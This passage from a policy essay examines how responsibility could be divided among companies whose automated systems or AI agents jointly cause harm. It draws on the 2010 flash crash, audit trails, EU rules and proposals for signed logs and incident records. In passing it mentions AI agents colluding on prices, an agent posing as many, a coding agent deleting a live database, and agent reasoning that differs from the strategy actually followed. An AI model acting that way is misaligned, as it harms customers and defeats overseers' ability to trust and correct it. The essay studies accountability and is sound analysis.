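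The liability rule also affects what companies choose to record. Under several-only liability, a missing log may make a company's own share harder to prove. Under joint and several liability, a company that might have to pay all the damages has a reason to record what its partners' agents did, because it will need those records to recover the partners' shares. It may still omit its own agent's mistakes.

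## Audits and records that cover several systems

An investigator apportioning a harm among systems with different owners would need to know which systems took part, what each received and produced, and in what order. This requires records from every owner that the investigator can join together. The investigator would also have to estimate what would have happened if one system had behaved differently, by rerunning the events or comparing similar cases. Finding fault would also require evidence of what each company knew and what precautions it could have taken.

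Hardly any laws require companies to keep all of this, or to keep it in a form that can be combined with other companies' records. The rules for the American stock market come closest. After a crash in 2010 to which trading programs at many firms had contributed, regulators required a combined record of every order.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered, all in little more than half an hour. The market had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe. That autumn, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published a joint account. It centered on a sale of E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index:

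1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned, according to the passages that TraderPlanet quotes.
2. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. It took no account of price or time, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains.
3. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, were among the first buyers. After building up about 3,300 contracts, they sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44.
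4. These firms then traded rapidly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
5. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
6. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the futures began to recover. In the stock market, more than 20,000 trades still went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

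Because of its volume target, the seller's program sold faster when other programs traded more. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would offer 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would offer 2,700, even though no new buyer had arrived. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale took five hours to sell, or about 250 a minute. On May 6 the program sold roughly 35,000 in under 14 minutes, about ten times as fast.

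In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". News reports nevertheless identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas company. CNNMoney (2010) quotes the company's defense that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. The point about other firms resembles the excuse from alternative cause.

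Later researchers emphasized other parts of the system. Using transaction records from the exchange, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency firms did not change how they traded when prices fell, which suggests that their programs did not malfunction. Trading patterns that were harmless on an ordinary day became harmful when combined with a very large sale. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen pointed instead to a breakdown of arbitrage between markets, which removed traders who would normally have bought futures as they became cheap.

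In April 2015, British police arrested another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, at the request of US prosecutors. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, to make other traders believe that many people wanted to sell. The CFTC alleged that his false orders had at times made up 20% to 29% of all E-Mini sell orders on the exchange's book on the day of the crash. But he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea established that he had deceived other traders, but not how much he had contributed to the crash.

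Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) studied the complete record of E-Mini orders and trades. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's spoofing had caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the official account that a large sale in a nervous market had caused it.

The sale, the high-frequency firms' habits, the breakdown of arbitrage and the spoofing could all have been but-for causes of a crash that large. How much the fund contributed also depends on what its sale is compared with, since selling the same contracts over five hours might have done little harm. Researchers had an almost perfect record of the futures market that day and still disagreed, because nobody could rerun the afternoon without Sarao's orders or with a slower sale.

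### A record of every order

On May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed what became the Consolidated Audit Trail. Until then, regulators had to piece events together from separate sources. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes that work as slow and prone to error, partly because records in different sources often had no common field to match them by.

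The audit trail solves the matching problem by linking identifiers. When a broker receives an order and sends it to an exchange, each firm reports what it did and its identifier for the order. The central database connects these identifiers under a single number, so an investigator can follow the order through several firms until someone fills or cancels it. Cancellations matter in spoofing cases because spoofers cancel nearly all their orders, but the older reporting system, which is still in use, covers only completed trades.

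The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and the exchanges reported that the system was fully running in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. Police had arrested Sarao just under five years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to process about 14.6 trillion records a year and cost about $56 million a year to run. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and its first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* lists some of the savings, including permission to delete data more than five years old.

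Privacy objections changed the system too. The original plan required customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers, but the SEC removed these requirements in stages, ending in January 2026. Regulators can still follow one customer's orders across brokers using a coded number, but they must ask the brokers separately for the customer's identity. This seems a reasonable compromise, because an investigator seldom needs a name to work out how orders affected one another.

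In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) says Congress, rather than the industry, would then pay for the system. Comments are due by January 25, 2027.

This record covers shares and stock options but not futures, so it would not include the fund's 75,000 contracts or Sarao's false orders. The rules also allow a broker's clock to be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, which is long enough for a trading program to react many times. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell which of two firms' programs acted first.

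### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a broader review than the audit trail provides, but only of one service at a time. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Google Search. At least once a year, the company behind each service must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, such as harm to elections, public health, children or users' mental health. The assessment has to consider how the recommender, the advertising system, content moderation, the terms of use and the company's data practices influence those risks. A company could not properly assess its recommender while ignoring the data that the ad system supplies to it.

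The company must then reduce the risks it finds and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and gives an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company publishes the assessments and audits, but may remove confidential information first.

The first risk assessments and audit reports appeared in late 2024. Most of the assessments rated how likely and how severe each risk was, described the company's safeguards, and rated the risk that remained. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed them in March 2025 found that they concentrated on what users post and covered too little of the harm from the platforms' own design, including recommenders. It also found too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked. The auditors mostly checked whether companies had the required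 procedures and followed them. They found some failures to comply, and some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations the European Commission was already investigating.

These documents are therefore weak evidence about causes. A rating of "medium" for a recommender's effect on elections does not show how many people the recommender affected or what the company compared it with. An auditor can confirm that a company held its risk meetings without learning whether its recommender changed anyone's views.

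The rules on data access may eventually produce better evidence. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. This data can include what individual users were shown and the results of a platform's own experiments, which outsiders have otherwise had to approximate with panels and bots. A platform can ask the authorities to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. The Act separately gives researchers a right to access public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing that access.

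None of these duties covers the combined effect of several companies' services. For the woman who moved from a search engine to extremist videos, the search company would assess its results and the video company its recommendations, but neither would have to examine whether certain search results make later recommendations more harmful. Even Google, which owns both a search engine and YouTube, must assess each separately. The Act lists cooperation with other platforms among the ways to reduce risks. The Commission, which supervises all the largest services, could also ask two companies for corresponding data, but the Act does not require them to record users' activity in a way that would allow anyone to match it.

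### Incident reports under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid, to report serious incidents. These are incidents that led "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

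Little of this applies yet. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz wrote in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026) that the guidelines on Article 73 would become binding that August. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses on the Act's list and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 73 has no effect. The duty to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months is also postponed. The reporting duty already in force is for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026.

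Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft guidelines assume a single event with a single system at fault. Their counterexamples include the flash crash and German fuel stations, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents, because outsiders may notice a pattern that no provider can see.

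*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the research institute Mila, points out that reports go to different authorities. The maker of a general-purpose model reports to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system built on it reports to a national authority. When several providers' systems interact, each provider can report only what appears in its own logs, so no authority receives a full account. Each model's maker might have had nothing to report in an experiment Nugteren cites, in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when either worked alone.

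The Act is broader than this criticism might suggest. An indirect link between a system and an incident is enough to trigger the reporting duty, and two providers could each have to report the same incident. The Act also requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. In May 2026, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification proposed that several modules that jointly influence a high-risk decision should count as one system. That could stop a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting up its software. But, as Nugteren points out, it would not cover separately controlled agents that meet by chance and serve no common high-risk purpose. The reporting duty also depends on a provider recognizing that its system probably contributed, which is hardest when the evidence is in someone else's logs.

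### Who can act on which risk

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, offers a way to find such gaps. In its August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort groups of AI agents into settings by how much authority the agents' owners share. For each setting, the table gives one risk they identify and controls they suggest.

| Setting | Example of a risk | Selected controls | Who can act |
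|---|---|---|---|
| One organization runs every agent | Agents treat an invented file as genuine | Record who created each file and on what evidence | The organization |
| Several organizations accept common rules | Pricing agents keep prices high without communicating | Watch prices across all sellers, and suspend agents that move together | The marketplace, or the participants by agreement |
| No common authority | One agent poses as many and vouches for itself | Tie each agent's identity to a verified person | Volunteers who adopt a shared standard |

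The middle row shows why a company's own controls may not be enough, even if it could apply them. Collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents collude, at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite research on German fuel stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after pricing programs spread. A seller has little reason to look for such a pattern in its own logs, so under the framework the marketplace would require monitoring from every seller.

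In the last setting, no one can require records or audits. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents each. A company that sends an agent there can restrict what its own agent does and treat all others as untrustworthy, but it cannot make them keep records.

Reid and colleagues also distinguish three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the cause of a harm. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions produced the harm together. They consider better record-keeping the answer to the first two. That seems optimistic about the second, since specialists who read complete logs of failed AI teams often disagreed about which steps were at fault. For the third, Reid and colleagues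 would attribute the outcome to the whole set of agents. They also suggest that organizations decide in advance which person or role will answer for a system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterward. Such a rule can settle who must respond to a complaint, but not how much each agent contributed.

### Identifiers for agents

An identifier shows who took part in an interaction. If a purchasing agent overpays on a marketplace, the buyer needs to know which seller's agent it dealt with and who is responsible for that agent. Reid and colleagues want each identifier to lead to a named owner and to be precise enough to distinguish two copies of the same agent, because one copy may have received a bad instruction that the other never saw.

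The technical standards for agents' credentials largely exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Canceling a credential is harder than issuing one because nobody keeps a list of everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

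The loss of privacy could be considerable. If every agent carries a permanent identifier tied to a verified person, the sites it visits could pool their records and reconstruct that person's shopping, reading and travel. Cryptographic methods can limit this by letting an agent prove one fact, such as that it has enough money, without disclosing its owner's bank balance. The identifiers could also be coded, like the customer numbers in the audit trail, so that investigators can connect the events but need a separate request to learn the person's name.

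Investigators can usually tell which feeds and search engines were involved, but not which accounts on them belong to the same user. Instagram's and YouTube's records, for example, do not show that two accounts belong to the same teenager. European data protection law partly solves this by letting users request their own data from each company and give all of it to a researcher. Those files generally list what a user watched and searched for, but much less of what she was shown and ignored.

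Identifying an agent does not show whether it made a difference. The authorities had access to the list of firms that traded E-Minis on May 6, 2010, within months, but the argument about what caused that day's flash crash lasted for years.

### Signed logs of each handoff

A log of handoffs, the points where one agent passes work to another, shows where an error entered. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, proposes that regulators require such logs. Each entry would record which agent acted, which company built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Without these logs, she argues, a court has no evidence for dividing fault between companies.

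Companies would also have to trust one another's logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign the record of what its own agents did with a cryptographic mark that only it can make but anyone can check. To avoid disclosing the log itself, a company could give its partners only a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing one word of the log would change the code, so the partners could later tell whether a log shown in court was the original. A signature proves that the company committed itself to that version, which makes it hard to substitute a more convenient one after something goes wrong, but it does not prove that the log is true.

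Even an accurate log of handoffs may leave out the important step. Suppose the research and checking agents that let a wrong population figure into a report had belonged to different companies. The log would show that the research agent sent the figure to the checker and that the checker approved it, but not whether the checker had opened the source, because any such check would have happened inside the second company. An investigator would also need a record of the checker's tool use. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it follows, so that reasoning would help less than it seems.

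More detailed logs can hold more confidential information and cost more to store. They can contain customers' medical or financial details, the private instructions that make one company's agent better than another's, and the limits of a company's negotiating position. For example, a seller who saw "may pay up to $20,000" in the log of a buyer's agent would know how much to ask for. Companies could keep the contents themselves and release them only to a court or an agreed investigator. Storage costs may also be hard to predict, since the volume of data in the stock market's case was ten times the estimate. Nugteren would make the detail of the logs, and how long companies keep them, proportional to the risk, which is sensible if regulators can tell beforehand which combinations of agents are risky.

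### Keeping old versions

Only an experiment comes close to showing what a particular system contributed to a harm, and it requires the version that was running at the time. Companies often update models, instructions and ranking software, and sometimes withdraw them. For example, nobody outside YouTube can test the recommender it used in 2017. If companies kept old versions in working order, an investigator could rerun a failure involving several companies' agents with one message corrected and see whether it happened again.

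The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of companies involved. Estimating a failure rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs. With four companies, each with its agents in either original or corrected form, there are 16 combinations to test, so a full division of responsibility, such as the Shapley value, would take about 1,600 runs. That may be practical for a short purchase, but not for a project that occupied the agents for a week.

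Trade secrecy is a greater obstacle than computing cost. A company is unlikely to hand its model to a competitor's expert. It could instead run the model on its own machines while an investigator accepted by all parties controls the inputs, but the investigator would need to confirm that the company was running the right version. A signed hash of the model, like those used for logs, would make this possible if the company had created one when the model was in use.

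To replay the original run, the operator would have to save what each tool returned as well as the model, because the websites, prices and stock levels that the agents saw will have changed. If a corrected agent then makes a request that no agent made in the original run, there is no saved response to it.

### Shared incident records

Shared incident records could show that two companies' agents often fail when working together, even if each failure may look like bad luck on its own. Both companies would then know to expect such failures. This would matter particularly for blame, because a company that had read about several identical failures could no longer plausibly deny that it had foreseen the next one.

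Reid and colleagues find that the main records of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect mostly harms that are already public. They therefore contain dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, but few of the subtler failures that companies discover and fix internally. Companies are reluctant to report these failures because they fear for their reputations, and probably also because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation has dealt with similar fears since 1976 through a reporting system run by NASA, which removes the names of the pilots and others who report mistakes.

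Removing names makes reporting safer but makes the reports less useful for assigning responsibility, because investigators can't tell which agents fail together without knowing which agents were involved. As a compromise, a trusted body could keep the names and publish only the patterns of failure.

Incident counts also mislead without a count of how often the systems worked together. Suppose a database contains 30 failures involving agents from companies A and B, and 10 involving A and C. If A and B's agents had completed 3 million tasks together and A and C's only 100,000, the failure rates would be 10 and 100 per million tasks, so the pair with fewer recorded failures would be ten times as likely to fail. Calculating such rates would require companies to disclose how much business their agents do with one another, which many would regard as more sensitive than the failures.
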